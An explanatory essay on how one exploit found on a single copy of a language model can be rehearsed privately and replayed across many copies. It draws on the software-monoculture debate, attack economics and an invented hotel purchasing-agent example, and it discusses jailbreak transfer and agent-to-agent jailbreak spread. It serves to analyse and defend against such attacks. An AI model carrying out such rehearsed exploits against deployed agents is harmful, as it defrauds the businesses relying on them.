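# Shared flaws in copies of an AI model: how far one exploit reaches

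## The argument that a flaw in one copy of an AI model is a flaw in every copy

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and continues it, one small piece at a time. Its responses depend on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets by training the model on a large body of text and usually doesn't change afterward. Training is expensive, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing by comparison, so a developer can spread the cost of training over millions of instances, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. A copy here means one running instance of a model, with its own conversation, instructions and tools. Two firms that rent the same model have different copies of it, even if one machine serves both.

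Copies with the same weights can still answer the same question differently, partly because of sampling. The model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, and the program picks one piece at random according to those probabilities. The copies also receive different inputs. A business that uses a model normally gives it a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before anything a customer or supplier writes. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, a 2026 framework for distinguishing a model from the system around it, counts the weights as part of the model. It treats the system prompt as an input that can be a core component of the deployed system but is not part of the model.

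An invented example will help. Suppose that a software company sells a purchasing agent, a program in which a language model reads suppliers' emails, compares prices and places orders, and that 2,000 small hotels use it. The model has a weakness for one kind of offer. When an email quotes a high "usual price" and a steep discount that runs out within the hour, the agent tends to accept without checking what the goods cost elsewhere. That tendency is a flaw, because a supplier can turn it to profit, and it is a shared flaw if every copy has it. An exploit is a particular input, or a course of dealing, that makes use of the flaw: here, an email in a certain wording that gets a hotel to pay 30 percent too much for towels. One flaw can support many exploits, so a filter that blocks this email leaves the tendency where it was. (A real flaw of the same sort is the habit, in models that write code,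 of recommending software packages that do not exist, under names that an attacker can then register.)

If the towel email works on nine out of ten further attempts after the supplier finds it, its replay success rate is 0.9. Much of the dispute about shared flaws is over how high this rate is in practice, and for which copies.

### The premises and where the objections land

The argument has four premises.

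1. Copies with identical weights give the same probabilities of response to the same input.
2. An attacker can rehearse privately on one copy until an exploit works.
3. Using a known exploit again is cheap.
4. People vary in what fools them, so a swindler must fit the trick to each person or fail with most of them.

It follows that discovering one flaw lets an attacker exploit the whole population of copies, in a way that would not work on the same number of people. Only the comparison with people depends on the premise that people vary. Someone who doubts that people vary much can still accept that one email would work on most of the hotels, but would deny that the hotels were safer with human buyers.

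The premise about identical weights is nearly true by definition. A model with weights θ assigns each possible response *r* a probability P(*r* | *c*, *m*; θ), where *c* is the system prompt and whatever else the copy has already read, and *m* is the attacker's message. If two copies have the same θ, *c* and *m*, these probabilities are the same, so the message has the same chance of success on both, though it may still succeed on one and fail on the other.

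Randomness is therefore a weaker objection than it looks. In an informal exchange on the programmers' forum Hacker News, the user danpalmer suggested thinking about language models as one thinks about employees who might be tricked. Another user, LegionMammal978, worried that the models were more like "a bunch of clones of the same individual". When a third user objected that a model's output is not deterministic, LegionMammal978 replied that the same input still leads to the same distribution of outputs, so the attacker needs only something that works with reasonable probability on the attacker's own copy. The comparison was with cloned plants, which one disease can devastate even though each plant grows slightly differently. Sampling doesn't contradict the premise that the copies have identical weights, but it weakens the inference that an attack with the same chance of working on each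 copy will work on every copy. At a replay success rate of 0.9, about 200 of the 2,000 hotels would turn down the first email.

Differing prompts raise a more serious objection. Even if the premise is true, it applies only to copies given the same input, and the hotels' copies get different inputs. Each reads the supplier's email alongside its own hotel's instructions and order history. A hotel that has told its agent never to pay more than last year's price may be immune to an email that works on another hotel's agent. Experiments would have to show how much protection this gives, since a strong exploit might work under nearly any instructions.

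If the hotels use agents built on several companies' models, the assumption that the agents are identical also fails. The argument then applies separately to each group of hotels using the same model. Rehearsing on one model helps an attacker against another only to the extent that the exploit transfers, meaning that it also works on models other than the one on which the attacker found it.

To rehearse, the dishonest supplier opens an account for a fictitious hotel, or rents the underlying model and writes a plausible system prompt for it, and tries wordings until one works. The real hotels see none of the failures, whereas a human buyer usually remembers a swindler's practice attempt. One participant in the Hacker News exchange, Retr0id, described this as refining a strategy "offline" until it works 99 percent of the time, and explained that "offline" meant invisible to the victim and did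 not require a model on the attacker's own computer. The developer can notice the rehearsals if the model is available only through its own service, but nobody can if the weights are available for anyone to download.

The claim that replay is cheap has the best economic support. According to *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), the cost of building a conventional software exploit (reverse engineering, construction and validation) is mostly fixed regardless of the number of users, so attackers concentrate on widely deployed systems. According to the same paper, however, AI agents are lowering these fixed costs, which makes small and obscure systems worth attacking too. As finding exploits becomes cheaper, a hotel gains less from using an unusual model, because an attacker can afford to search for a separate exploit against it.

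The remaining difference is that people vary. A Hacker News commenter, lazide, expresses the common intuition that people fall on a bell curve, that a few are nearly impossible to fool, and that moving a particular person takes effort spent on that person. Phishing is an obvious counterexample, since one fraudulent email goes to thousands of people and some of them click. In the exchange about clones, a former employee of the security firm NCC Group recalled that the firm advised customers against including phishing in its tests because "the success rate is 100%". Presumably the figure counts companies in which somebody clicked, since no phishing email fools an entire staff. If so, an attacker who needs only one way into a company can get it from people as reliably as from software. But an attacker who profits from each separate victim, like the towel supplier, cares about the share who give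 in, and human variety could still make a large difference to that share.

### First statements of the argument about AI

The argument first appeared in computer security, in a 2003 report on software monoculture, the condition in which most computers run the same software and so share its flaws. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) applied it to AI in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, which introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that one developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. When so much is built on so few models, they wrote, one improvement can benefit everyone, but "any flaws in the model are blindly inherited by all adapted models". They expected a foundation model to have the same role in security as an operating system has in ordinary software. It would be a prime target because so many applications depend on it, but it could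 also be a "choke point" where one defense protects them all, since its provider can spend far more on security than the developer of any single application could.

The claim about adapted models is broader and less certain than the one about copies, whose weights are unchanged. Adapting a model often means training it further, which changes the weights, and Bommasani and colleagues say only that attacks on the original "could more easily transfer" to its descendants. They also cite a result that bears on the objection from differing prompts. In 2019, Wallace and others found a single trigger that, when added to any input, could make language models such as GPT-2 produce a predefined piece of text. An attacker facing 2,000 different system prompts would want an exploit like this. But GPT-2 is very weak by present standards, so the result shows that such exploits can exist but is little evidence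 of how common they are now.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that because training is so expensive, many deployed instances share "similar or identical learned components", which may leave agents built on them open to correlated failures, in which many go wrong together. As evidence, it cites several studies that found jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to break its own safety rules, that work on more than one model. It leaves open whether giving each agent a different "personality" or different ethical principles in its prompt would make the agents diverse enough, and whether further training could do so.

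Hammond and colleagues look at the whole network of interacting agents. If a few similar models power most agents, those models become critical nodes, and the agents built on them share failure modes, security vulnerabilities and biases. Overlapping training data could make this worse, as could training models on text that other models wrote. Hammond and colleagues also note that the arrival of new companies with cheaper top-tier models works in the opposite direction. Their suggested remedies include more diverse agents and underlying models, monitoring for correlated behavior, and gradual release of updates.

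Gu and others (2024) showed that an attacker could replay an exploit across many agents with almost no effort. In a network of up to a million agents, one adversarial image could set off a jailbreak that spread from agent to agent through their routine exchanges. The number of steps needed to compromise the network grew only with the logarithm of its size. The hotels' agents do not exchange messages with one another, so the towel supplier would still have to send 2,000 emails, but that would hardly deter it.

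These works argue mostly from the structure of the industry and from experiments done for other purposes. They do not quantify how often one fixed exploit succeeds across copies. The harm from a successful exploit can also vary between copies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that a common weakness may affect many applications but adds that local safeguards and conditions shape the consequences. For example, a hotel whose agent can only draft orders for a manager to sign may lose nothing. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) presents the most pointed recent version of the argument, attributing the danger to models sharing a weakness rather than to the weakness of any one model. It warns that even a varied set of models may share vulnerabilities, because distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, can pass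 the teacher model's defects to every student model.

### Outages and similar answers

Bommasani and colleagues write that "a bias or failure of service" in a foundation model could ripple outward, like a faulty part in many cars or airplanes. These are two different problems, and anyone judging an exploit has to keep them separate. An outage stops every copy at once because the copies depend on the same servers or network, and it can happen without anyone discovering a trick. The remedies also differ. Hotels that rented the same weights from a second hosting company would keep working through the first company's outage but would still accept the towel email. Hotels that switched to a different model on the original host might refuse the email but still go down in the outage.

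Similar answers can be mistaken for a shared flaw. *What's up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?*, an online post, describes asking several companies' models for an interesting fact about the ocean. Claude and Gemini each considered a list of options and chose the same fact, that the ocean produces over half of the world's oxygen. The models are alike in some way, but it is hard to see how anyone could exploit the similarity.

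Similarity can also do serious harm without an attacker. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) studies what it calls outcome homogenization, in which decision systems that share data or a foundation model treat the same individuals in the same way, so if one system wrongly rejects a person, the others may too. This is unjust, but it becomes a shared flaw in the sense used here only when someone can choose the input and gain from the response. For example, an applicant who learned of a phrase that every such system favors could use it to exploit them all.

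Similar answers are also a problem when a business uses copies to check one another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a report from the Australian research organization Gradient Institute, uses the term "monoculture collapse" for cases where agents that are meant to back each other up fail together on the same inputs. The risk is highest when all the agents run the same base model, which the report describes as the status quo. *Scaling Sameness*, a later explainer from Gradient Institute, points out that such a failure looks like successful confirmation from the outside, because several agents examined the case and all agreed.

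For the hotels, a second copy that approves the first one's orders is therefore a doubtful safeguard. It might still work, because it gets a different question ("is this a fair price?") and identical weights guarantee equal chances only for equal inputs. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which considers software that one model writes, defends and tests, argues that whatever makes a model prone to overlook a vulnerability in one role makes it prone to overlook the same vulnerability in the others. A few lines of ordinary code could compare each order with last year's invoice without depending on the model's weights.

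## What the debate over identical software established

Long before copies of AI models were a concern, computer scientists disagreed over whether it was dangerous for most computers to run the same program. Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley argued in *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (1997) that it was. Manufacturers try to make every copy of a program identical because identical copies behave predictably and are easier to distribute and maintain, but an attack developed on one machine will then probably work on thousands of others. If attackers had to tailor each intrusion to a particular machine, the extra work would be worthwhile only for sites with very valuable information, and those sites could afford stronger protection. There was already some evidence that differences between computers limit an attack. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine across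 the internet, could infect only a few types of computer.

### Redundancy and diversity

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied the argument to Microsoft, whose Windows operating system accounted for 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. A trade association that had long opposed Microsoft in antitrust proceedings published the report. Dan Geer, its first author, lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting company @Stake after it came out (eWeek, *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, 2006).

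Geer and six co-authors distinguished two ways of preparing for failure, redundancy and diversity. Redundancy means keeping spare machines that can do the same job, and it works well against random faults. If each of two computers breaks down on one day in a hundred, and the breakdowns are unrelated, both will be down together on only about one day in ten thousand. Redundancy does little against an attack that can reach every machine, because the spare has the same flaw as the computer it replaces. Geer and colleagues argued that protection against such an attack requires diversity, meaning more than one kind of computer and more than one brand of operating system. They were most afraid of "cascade failure", in which each infected machine attacks others. The Nimda and Slammer worms had spread quickly through Windows computers, and according to the report they could do so because they "did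 not have to guess much about the target computers".

The report proposed that no operating system should make up more than 50 percent of the installed base in a government or a critical industry. It gave no derivation for this limit, and later work suggested that the limit was too high. Geer's *The Evolution of Security* (ACM Queue, 2007) cited simulations at George Mason University in which the risk of a general collapse jumped once about 40 percent of computers were alike.

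### Geer's formula

How small a risk to each computer is enough to endanger a whole office? Geer (2005), in *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope*, worked this out in a few lines. Let *x* be the probability that an outside attack infects any one computer during some period, and let *y* be the number of computers in the office. One computer escapes infection with probability 1 − *x*. If the infections are independent, all of the computers escape with probability (1 − *x*)^*y*, so the probability that at least one becomes infected is

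1 − (1 − *x*)^*y*.

Setting this equal to one half and solving for *x* gives *x* = 1 − 0.5^(1/*y*). For an office of 5,000 computers, *x* is about 0.00014, or 1 in 7,200. That risk would seem negligible to any one employee, but it gives the office an even chance of an infection. For 100,000 computers, the figure is about 1 in 144,000. In Geer's web browsing example, each of the 5,000 employees visits one of 25 million websites at random, and about 3,400 infected sites are enough for even odds.

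Actual risks were probably much higher than 1 in 7,200. Geer estimated that attackers controlled about 15 percent of the world's desktop computers. He assumed that they captured 30,000 a day, that each stayed captured for 100 days, and that there were 200 million in all. These inputs give 1.5 percent, not 15, but even at that rate an office of 46 computers would have an even chance of at least one infection.

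The formula gives the chance that an infection gets in, and a varied office could have just as high a chance. Monoculture matters because of Geer's explicit further assumption that an infection, once inside, spreads to every machine. In a varied office, it would stop at machines that lacked the flaw. The formula also assumes that computers are infected independently, which is questionable when they are identical. If one malicious web page can infect everyone who visits it, infections will cluster. For the same *x*, the office will then have more periods with no infections, and more with many at once, than the formula predicts.

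For the 2,000 hotels, the formula would give only the supplier's chance of fooling at least one, which is nearly 1 for any exploit worth using. It would not give the number of hotels that pay.

### Replies to the 2003 report

Many critics accepted that a monoculture is less secure but thought that the expense of diversity would outweigh the benefit. Replying to Geer in Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), Dave Aucsmith argued that businesses standardize to spend less on buying, running and maintaining computers, and that security is only one consideration. A firm with several operating systems would also have to develop its custom applications for each one. Aucsmith compared the choice to that of an airline, which does not fly as many types of aircraft as possible just to guard against a design defect grounding one of them. According to an attendee's notes (cdevers, *USENIX '04*, 2004),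 Scott Charney of Microsoft used the same comparison in a 2004 debate with Geer. He said that Southwest Airlines flew a single type of plane, which any of its pilots could fly, and accepted the risk that regulators might ground it.

A second group of replies concerned repair. The software engineer John Carroll argued that standardized systems are easier to patch thoroughly than a mixed population, where flaws can go unnoticed in unfamiliar programs (*CCIA Microsoft report*, 2003, a mailing-list copy of his column). In *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (ADTmag, 2004), Mike Gunderloy argued that developers start work on a patch when a worm strikes a database program, whereas a potato crop struck by blight is lost. He also doubted that scarce security staff could protect eight different web servers as well as one.

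The record of patching was less encouraging than this implies. Geer and colleagues had noted that the patch was already six months old when Slammer struck. *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?* (Geer, 2004) cited data from the scanning company Qualys showing that patching follows a half-life curve. In each interval of the same length, half of the remaining vulnerable systems get the patch. After five intervals, about 3 percent are still vulnerable, which is 6 million machines in a population of 200 million.

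Marcus Ranum, a security specialist, denied that there was a monoculture. He listed ways that Windows computers differ, including patch levels, firewall rules, browser settings and antivirus software. Geer quoted this list in the debate and replied that a monoculture "does not imply identicality". It requires only that the share of machines with a common vulnerability exceed some critical threshold. The following March, in the mailing-list message *Re: MJR on Linux/OSS*, Ranum (2005) still called the concept "ridiculous" for the time being, and added that administration costs "go off the chart" as systems become more varied. Geer seems right about the definition, but the differences Ranum listed may still determine how many machines a given attack reaches. A firewall rule that blocks a worm's connection protects the computer, but an unusual browser setting probably does nothing against a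 worm that doesn't use the browser.

Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors in 2003, came to accept much of this. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, part of a 2010 exchange with Ranum, he still held that monocultures are dangerous but identified three flaws in the original analysis. The first was Ranum's point that machines differ. Schneier's example was the Storm worm, which affected between 1 million and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1 percent. He credited updated antivirus software, locked-down networks "or whatever", so the example does not show how much protection any particular difference gave. The second flaw was that the analysis had played down the drawbacks of diversity. One operating system locked down by experts is much safer than two configured by less expert administrators.

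The third point was that a few alternatives provide very little diversity. South American farmers grew hundreds of varieties of potato, whereas a company might manage two operating systems, and "two is little better than one". Charney had similarly argued in 2004 that an attacker could bring down a network that was half Windows and half Linux by writing an attack for each, so diversity would require millions of platforms to have a significant effect. The worry was realistic, since Nimda could already spread through any of five separate vulnerabilities.

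How much a second system helps depends partly on how many flaws it shares with the first. In *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) counted shared vulnerabilities among 11 operating systems, using 18 years of entries in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Several combinations shared few vulnerabilities, and Garcia and colleagues concluded that choosing systems carefully could avoid or substantially reduce common flaws. They cautioned that the database could not support definitive conclusions, partly because it lists only flaws that someone has found and reported. Still, the result counts against the strongest reading of "two is little better than one". An attacker facing a well-chosen pair usually needs two exploits, and how much harder that makes the attack depends on how hard exploits are to find.

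Schneier also argued that a varied network may be less safe than a uniform one, because its security is mostly that of its weakest part. This is true if a single compromised machine opens the way to the rest. Two operating systems then give the attacker two sets of flaws to search, and one success is enough. If the attacker gains from each machine separately, however, a flaw in one system leaves the users of the other unharmed. (The same distinction matters in choosing between one AI model and several.)

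In a 2004 discussion on the blog Freedom to Tinker, the computer scientist Ed Felten called the extra security risk of using a popular product the "monoculture penalty". The penalty arises because attackers prefer popular targets, and because an infection spreads faster when a high proportion of the machines it tries are vulnerable. Customers who take the penalty into account have a reason to choose a less common product, so the market may in some cases strike the right balance between safety and compatibility. But each new customer of the popular product also raises the penalty for its existing customers, and has no reason to consider the harm to them. Economists call this effect an externality. Because of it, people will adopt the popular product too readily, even if they all fully understand the danger.

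Felten's argument explains why warnings alone would not have produced diversity, but it doesn't establish that a monoculture is worse on balance, because the benefits of compatibility may exceed the total penalty. Felten also noted that researchers were still working on a way to keep the compatibility while reducing the shared risk.

### Three classes of attack

The United States Air Force had to make a practical decision on the matter in 2007. It planned to require nearly the same versions of the operating system and applications on all new desktop computers, and its chief information officer's staff asked for a workshop on the risks. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, presents the conclusions that Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University drew from it. They sorted attacks into three classes according to who had introduced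 the vulnerability:

- A configuration attack uses a mistake in how an administrator or user set up the machine, such as leaving private files open to everyone on the network.
- A technology attack uses an error that the software's own developers made in its design or programming.
- A trust attack uses a mistaken assumption, on the part of whoever designed the network, that some other machine or program is trustworthy.

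A monoculture helps against configuration attacks. Setting up a computer securely is difficult, and if every machine is different, some administrator will almost certainly get it wrong. If all the machines are the same, experts can carefully prepare one configuration and lock it.

With technology attacks the effect is the opposite because, as Forrest and colleagues had pointed out, an error in the program is present on every machine, however well the experts configured it.

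Diversity can make trust attacks easier. Machines inside an organization usually trust one another more than they trust outsiders, so an intruder who controls one can use it to attack the others. If the machines are all different, the intruder has more vulnerabilities to choose from for the first break-in. Schneier's point about the weakest part therefore depends on trust between the machines. Schneider recommended reducing that trust by giving each program only the permissions it needs.

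Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to go ahead with the monoculture and add artificial diversity, meaning automatic random changes that make copies of a program differ internally but still do the same job. They reasoned that configuration mistakes were "low-hanging fruit" and that attackers were unlikely to bother with anything subtler while these were available. Once a locked configuration removed those mistakes, attackers would turn to errors in the software itself, and the Air Force would need artificial diversity by then. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) repeated the recommendation for a wider audience and called the combination "a very sensible defense".

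The advice depends on configuration attacks being common. The participants believed they were, but nobody had given them data, and the workshop report says the National Security Agency could check. An organization that already configured its machines well would gain less from uniformity but would still be more exposed to technology attacks.

### Address space randomization

Birman and Schneider wanted the Air Force to begin its use of artificial diversity with address space randomization, which Microsoft had built into its Windows Vista operating system. It protects mainly against an error called a buffer overflow.

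A running program keeps its instructions and data in the computer's memory, where every location has a numbered address. When the program starts a subtask, it stores the address of the instruction to return to afterward. Suppose the subtask copies a user's name into a fixed-size space without checking the name's length. A name that is too long will run past the end of the space and may overwrite the return address. An attacker can choose the extra characters so that they put a different address there. When the subtask ends, the program goes to that address and runs the instructions it finds, which may be the attacker's own.

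For this to work, the attacker needs to know how far the return address is from the beginning of the space, and where in memory to find the instructions to run. If every copy of the program arranges its memory the same way, an attacker can work out both numbers on one machine and use them on all the others. With randomization, the operating system puts the main blocks of a program's memory in randomly chosen places when it loads the program, and adjusts the program's own references to match, so an honest user notices no change. The programmer's error is still there and the long name still overwrites the return address, but the address the attacker supplied is probably wrong.

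Forrest and colleagues tested an early version of the idea in 1997. They modified a compiler, the tool that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, so that it added between 8 and 64 bytes of unused space, in steps of 8, whenever a program asked for more than 16 bytes of a certain kind of temporary memory. This stopped a known attack on a Linux printing program, with a negligible effect on speed in tests of two other programs. The demonstration covered only one attack. The padding had only eight possible sizes, so an attacker who could try repeatedly might soon guess the right one, and the method did not hide the location of the attacker's instructions. But it was much cheaper than paying programmers to write several independent versions of a program, which may share mistakes anyway.

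Even good memory randomization gives only probabilistic protection. If there are *N* equally likely arrangements of memory, an exploit with a fixed address will succeed on about one machine in *N*. With 1,000 arrangements and a million machines, that is about 1,000 machines. The arrangement also has to remain secret. One speaker at the workshop described successful attacks on randomization schemes, and Schneider's report warns that the record a computer saves after a failed attack might reveal the secret. *N-Variant Systems*, by Cox, Evans and colleagues, proposes a design that needs no secret. The system runs several variants of a program on the same input and checks for differences in their behavior, so an attacker has to compromise all of the variants with one input.

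On most of the machines where the attack fails, the program crashes, often within a few instructions. The crash prevents a thief from copying files, but an enemy who only wanted to stop the computers has succeeded. Schneider's report stressed this limitation because the Air Force needs its command systems to keep running during combat.

A more basic limitation is that randomization can change only what the program's specification leaves open. Forrest and colleagues called the specified behavior "the box" and proposed to surround it with noise. They acknowledged that many exploitable holes are "within the box", where this noise has no effect. If a bank's program is designed to reset a password for anyone who knows the customer's date of birth, it will do so however its memory is arranged. Birman and Schneider similarly observed that standards for web pages and email are themselves a kind of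 monoculture, so running different programs that follow the same standard does not protect against a flaw in that standard.

### Where AI models differ from ordinary software

The weights of an AI model correspond to the program, and the system prompt and tools correspond to the configuration, so the three classes of attack apply quite well to the hotels. A hotel that lets its purchasing agent pay invoices without a limit has made a configuration mistake. The towel email is a technology attack because the agent's weakness for steep discounts is in the weights. If the hotel's accounting software pays every order from the agent without checking it, a supplier who has fooled the agent also benefits from misplaced trust.

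Birman and Schneider's case for uniform configuration also applies to AI agents. The company that sells the agent can prepare one careful set of instructions and spending limits for all 2,000 hotels. If 2,000 managers each wrote their own, some would make bad mistakes. Even with a uniform configuration, the hotels would still share the risk from flaws in the model's weights.

Ranum's argument about differing machines applies less well to AI models. A firewall is separate from the program it protects and blocks a connection no matter what the program would have done with it. A system prompt works only through the model. An instruction never to pay more than last year's price makes overpayment less likely, perhaps much less likely, but the model can still fail to follow it. A limit in the payment software is closer to a firewall, because it blocks any payment above it, whatever the model has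 decided.

Flaws may be easier to repair in AI models than they were in Windows in 2003, at least in one respect. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can replace the weights or add a filter for all customers at once, so no hotel has to install a patch. If people have downloaded the weights and run them on their own machines, some may never install the fix. Changing the weights is also less exact than correcting a line of code, and further training that removes the discount flaw could alter how the agent treats ordinary offers.

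Artificial diversity is the hardest of these ideas to transfer. Address space randomization works because the attack depends on an arrangement of memory that has nothing to do with the program's job. The towel email depends on how the model responds to the meaning of an offer, and judging offers is the agent's job. Randomizing the memory of the computers that run the model would leave that response unchanged. In Forrest's terms, the flaw is within the box. Some exploits against AI models are strings of characters with no evident meaning. A random change in spelling or spacing that an honest supplier would never notice could spoil one of these, but a plain English email about cheap towels would survive it.

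The worms that alarmed Geer and colleagues are a close precedent only for AI agents that pass messages to one another, as in the simulated network where one image set off a jailbreak that spread from agent to agent. The 40 percent threshold applies to that kind of attack. The hotels' agents work separately, so the supplier's income should rise roughly in proportion to the number of hotels with the vulnerable model, and there is no reason to expect a sudden jump at any particular market share. A buffer overflow with the right addresses also works almost every time on machines with the same memory layout, while even a well-tested email has some chance of failing at each hotel because sampling makes the model's responses vary.

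## Calculating how many copies one exploit reaches and when it pays to look for it

Suppose a trick picked at random has probability *q* of working on a model, and for simplicity that a trick that works on the model works on every copy. The trick then works on all *N* identical copies with probability *q* and otherwise on none, whereas it works on about *qN* of *N* targets that vary independently. The average is *qN* in both cases, but the number varies much more for identical copies, with a standard deviation of *N*√(*q*(1 − *q*)) compared with √(*Nq*(1 − *q*)) for independent targets.

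With a million targets and *q* = 0.01, a trick opens 10,000 targets on average. If the targets are independent, the standard deviation is about 100, and nearly every trick opens between 9,700 and 10,300 of them. If the targets are identical copies, the standard deviation is about 99,500, because one trick in 100 opens all million and the rest open none.

An insurer covering all the targets would care about this difference, since a million claims at once could bankrupt a company that can easily pay 10,000. Identical copies also lead to more harm on average if the attacker can rehearse. The averages are equal for one random trick, which is what *q* describes, but an attacker who can rehearse has no reason to send out a random one.

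### What a search changes

If each new trick has a 1 percent chance of working, an attacker needs 100 tries on average to find one that does. The chance of success is about 50 percent after 69 tries and 95 percent after 299. The attacker can make all of these tries on a single rented copy, then send the successful trick to the others, and it will work on all million copies.

The same rehearsal barely helps against independent targets. A trick that has worked on one is no more likely than any other to work on the next, so it still works on about 10,000 of the million. The attacker could send all 100 tricks to every target, and at least one would work on about 63 percent of them, but that would take 100 million messages. Against identical copies, 100 private tries and a million messages are enough, because a test on one copy shows what will happen on the rest.

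Most real populations fall somewhere between these extremes. A correlation coefficient, ρ, can describe where. Once a trick has worked on one target, its chance of working on another is *q* + ρ(1 − *q*), which equals *q* when ρ is 0 and equals 1 when ρ is 1. The standard deviation is √(*Nq*(1 − *q*)(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)). For a million targets and *q* = 0.01, this gives:

| Targets | Chance that a trick that worked on one works on another | Average reach of a random trick | Standard deviation | Average reach of a rehearsed trick |
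|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 1% | 10,000 | about 100 | about 10,000 |
| Slightly alike (ρ = 0.01) | about 2% | 10,000 | about 9,950 | about 20,000 |
| Identical (ρ = 1) | 100% | 10,000 | about 99,500 | 1,000,000 |

A correlation of only 0.01 doubles the reach of a rehearsed trick and makes the spread about 100 times as large. For copies of one model, the chance in the second column is the replay success rate, *s*, so a rehearsed exploit reaches about *sN* copies on the first attempt. *s* will usually be below 1 because of sampling and differing prompts.

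### When the search pays

Whether anyone bothers to search depends on money. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, starts from the constraint that a criminal who wants to make a profit needs an average gain greater than the cost. The average has to cover failed attacks as well as successful ones, and the cost has to include finding victims and turning access into cash. For copies of a model, let *g* be the gain from each copy on which the exploit works, *F* the cost of the search, and *c* the cost of each attempt. The search pays when

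*Nsg* > *F* + *Nc*.

Suppose each successful attempt gains the attacker 2 cents, the replay success rate is 0.1, the search costs $1,000 and attempts cost almost nothing. Each attempt then brings in 0.2 cents on average, so the attacker breaks even at 500,000 copies. A million copies would bring in $2,000, for a profit of $1,000, while 100,000 copies would bring in only $200, for a loss of $800.

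Even a small cost per attempt can greatly raise the number of copies needed to break even. If each attempt costs a tenth of a cent, that number doubles to a million, and if it costs a fifth of a cent, no number of copies is enough. The search cost depends on how hard the model is to fool. At $10 a try and *q* = 0.01, the average search costs $1,000, and halving *q* would double both the search cost and the number of copies needed.

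The towel supplier from the earlier example can target only 2,000 hotels, but its replay success rate is 0.9. A $1,000 search pays if the supplier gains more than 56 cents from each hotel where the exploit works. A 30 percent overcharge brings in that much on any order with a fair price above $1.85.

Herley calls an attack scalable if its cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked, and says most kinds of attack are not scalable because they take some effort for each target. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing passwords from the names of people's dogs. An attacker may occasionally get into a bank account this way, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the information is worth. Copies of a model share the same flaws, so an attacker who finds an exploit for one copy can use it on the others without searching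 again.

This could take away a protection that small businesses now have. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an attacker who puts effort into each target has to choose targets of well above average value, and so ignores nearly everyone. A dishonest supplier who had to study each hotel's human buyer would probably not bother with small hotels, but one who has studied the purchasing agent once can profit from all the hotels that use it.

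Herley's other constraint is that stolen access is hard to turn into money. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with stolen passwords needs accomplices to pass the money on before the bank notices. Herley cites a market in which criminals paid roughly $100 to $180 for access to a thousand infected computers, or 10 to 18 cents each. By that standard, the assumed gain of 2 cents per copy is low. The towel supplier also gets money more easily than the password thief, because the hotel makes an ordinary payment for goods. However, a hotel that notices the overcharge can dispute the invoice.

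At least one experiment has measured how much it costs to search for exploits with AI. On October 3, 2025, Anthropic ran AI agents against 2,849 recently deployed smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain, none of which had known vulnerabilities. Agents built on two models, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both found two new flaws and produced exploits worth $3,694. Running GPT-5 cost $3,476, leaving a margin of $218. That doesn't include the cost of turning the proceeds into spendable money, so a real thief might have lost money. But the agents had to examine thousands of different programs to find two worth robbing. If many of the contracts had shared a flaw, finding it once could have let a thief take money from all of them.

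### Money pumps

Some flaws are so small that they are worth looking for only because the model has many copies. The standard example in philosophy and economics is the money pump, a cycle of trades that takes money from an agent with inconsistent preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosophical study of whether such preferences are irrational, begins with a professor in 1955 choosing among three contracts. The professor prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because in each case the higher rank is worth a slightly lower salary. But the professor also prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship, because it pays much more. The dean charges $20 for each exchange. After three exchanges, the professor has the original contract back and is $60 poorer, and the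 dean can start again.

Suppose a purchasing agent has a cycle of this kind over three delivery schedules, and a supplier can gain 2 cents each time it leads a copy around the cycle. If finding the cycle costs $1,000 and one copy in ten goes along, the supplier would earn only $4 from 2,000 hotels with one copy each, but $2,000 from a million copies. If each copy that went along completed the cycle ten times, the supplier would break even at 50,000 copies, though no owner would lose more than 20 cents.

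The professor could escape by foreseeing that the exchanges lead back to the first contract, minus some money, and stopping at the assistant post. *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts this objection to the simple version and constructs others that survive it. In one, the exploiter first offers to end the dealing for a small fee, which leaves the professor with the full professorship. If the professor refuses, the exploiter offers the associate post and, after another refusal, the assistant post. The professor can foresee choosing the assistant post at the last step and therefore taking the associate post at the step before. But the professor prefers even the full professorship minus the fee to the associate post, and so pays the fee immediately, although refusing every offer would have kept the full professorship for free.

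A copy of a language model may have no opportunity to think ahead. If each trade happens in a new conversation and the business keeps no record that the model can read, the copy has no way to detect that its trades form a cycle. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that language models are bound to have cyclic preferences across separate conversations, because picking a likely continuation of a text differs from picking the most valuable action. The argument depends on assumptions about how an ideally rational model would assign probabilities to sentences, and Goldstein accepts that a model may avoid cyclic preferences within a single conversation.

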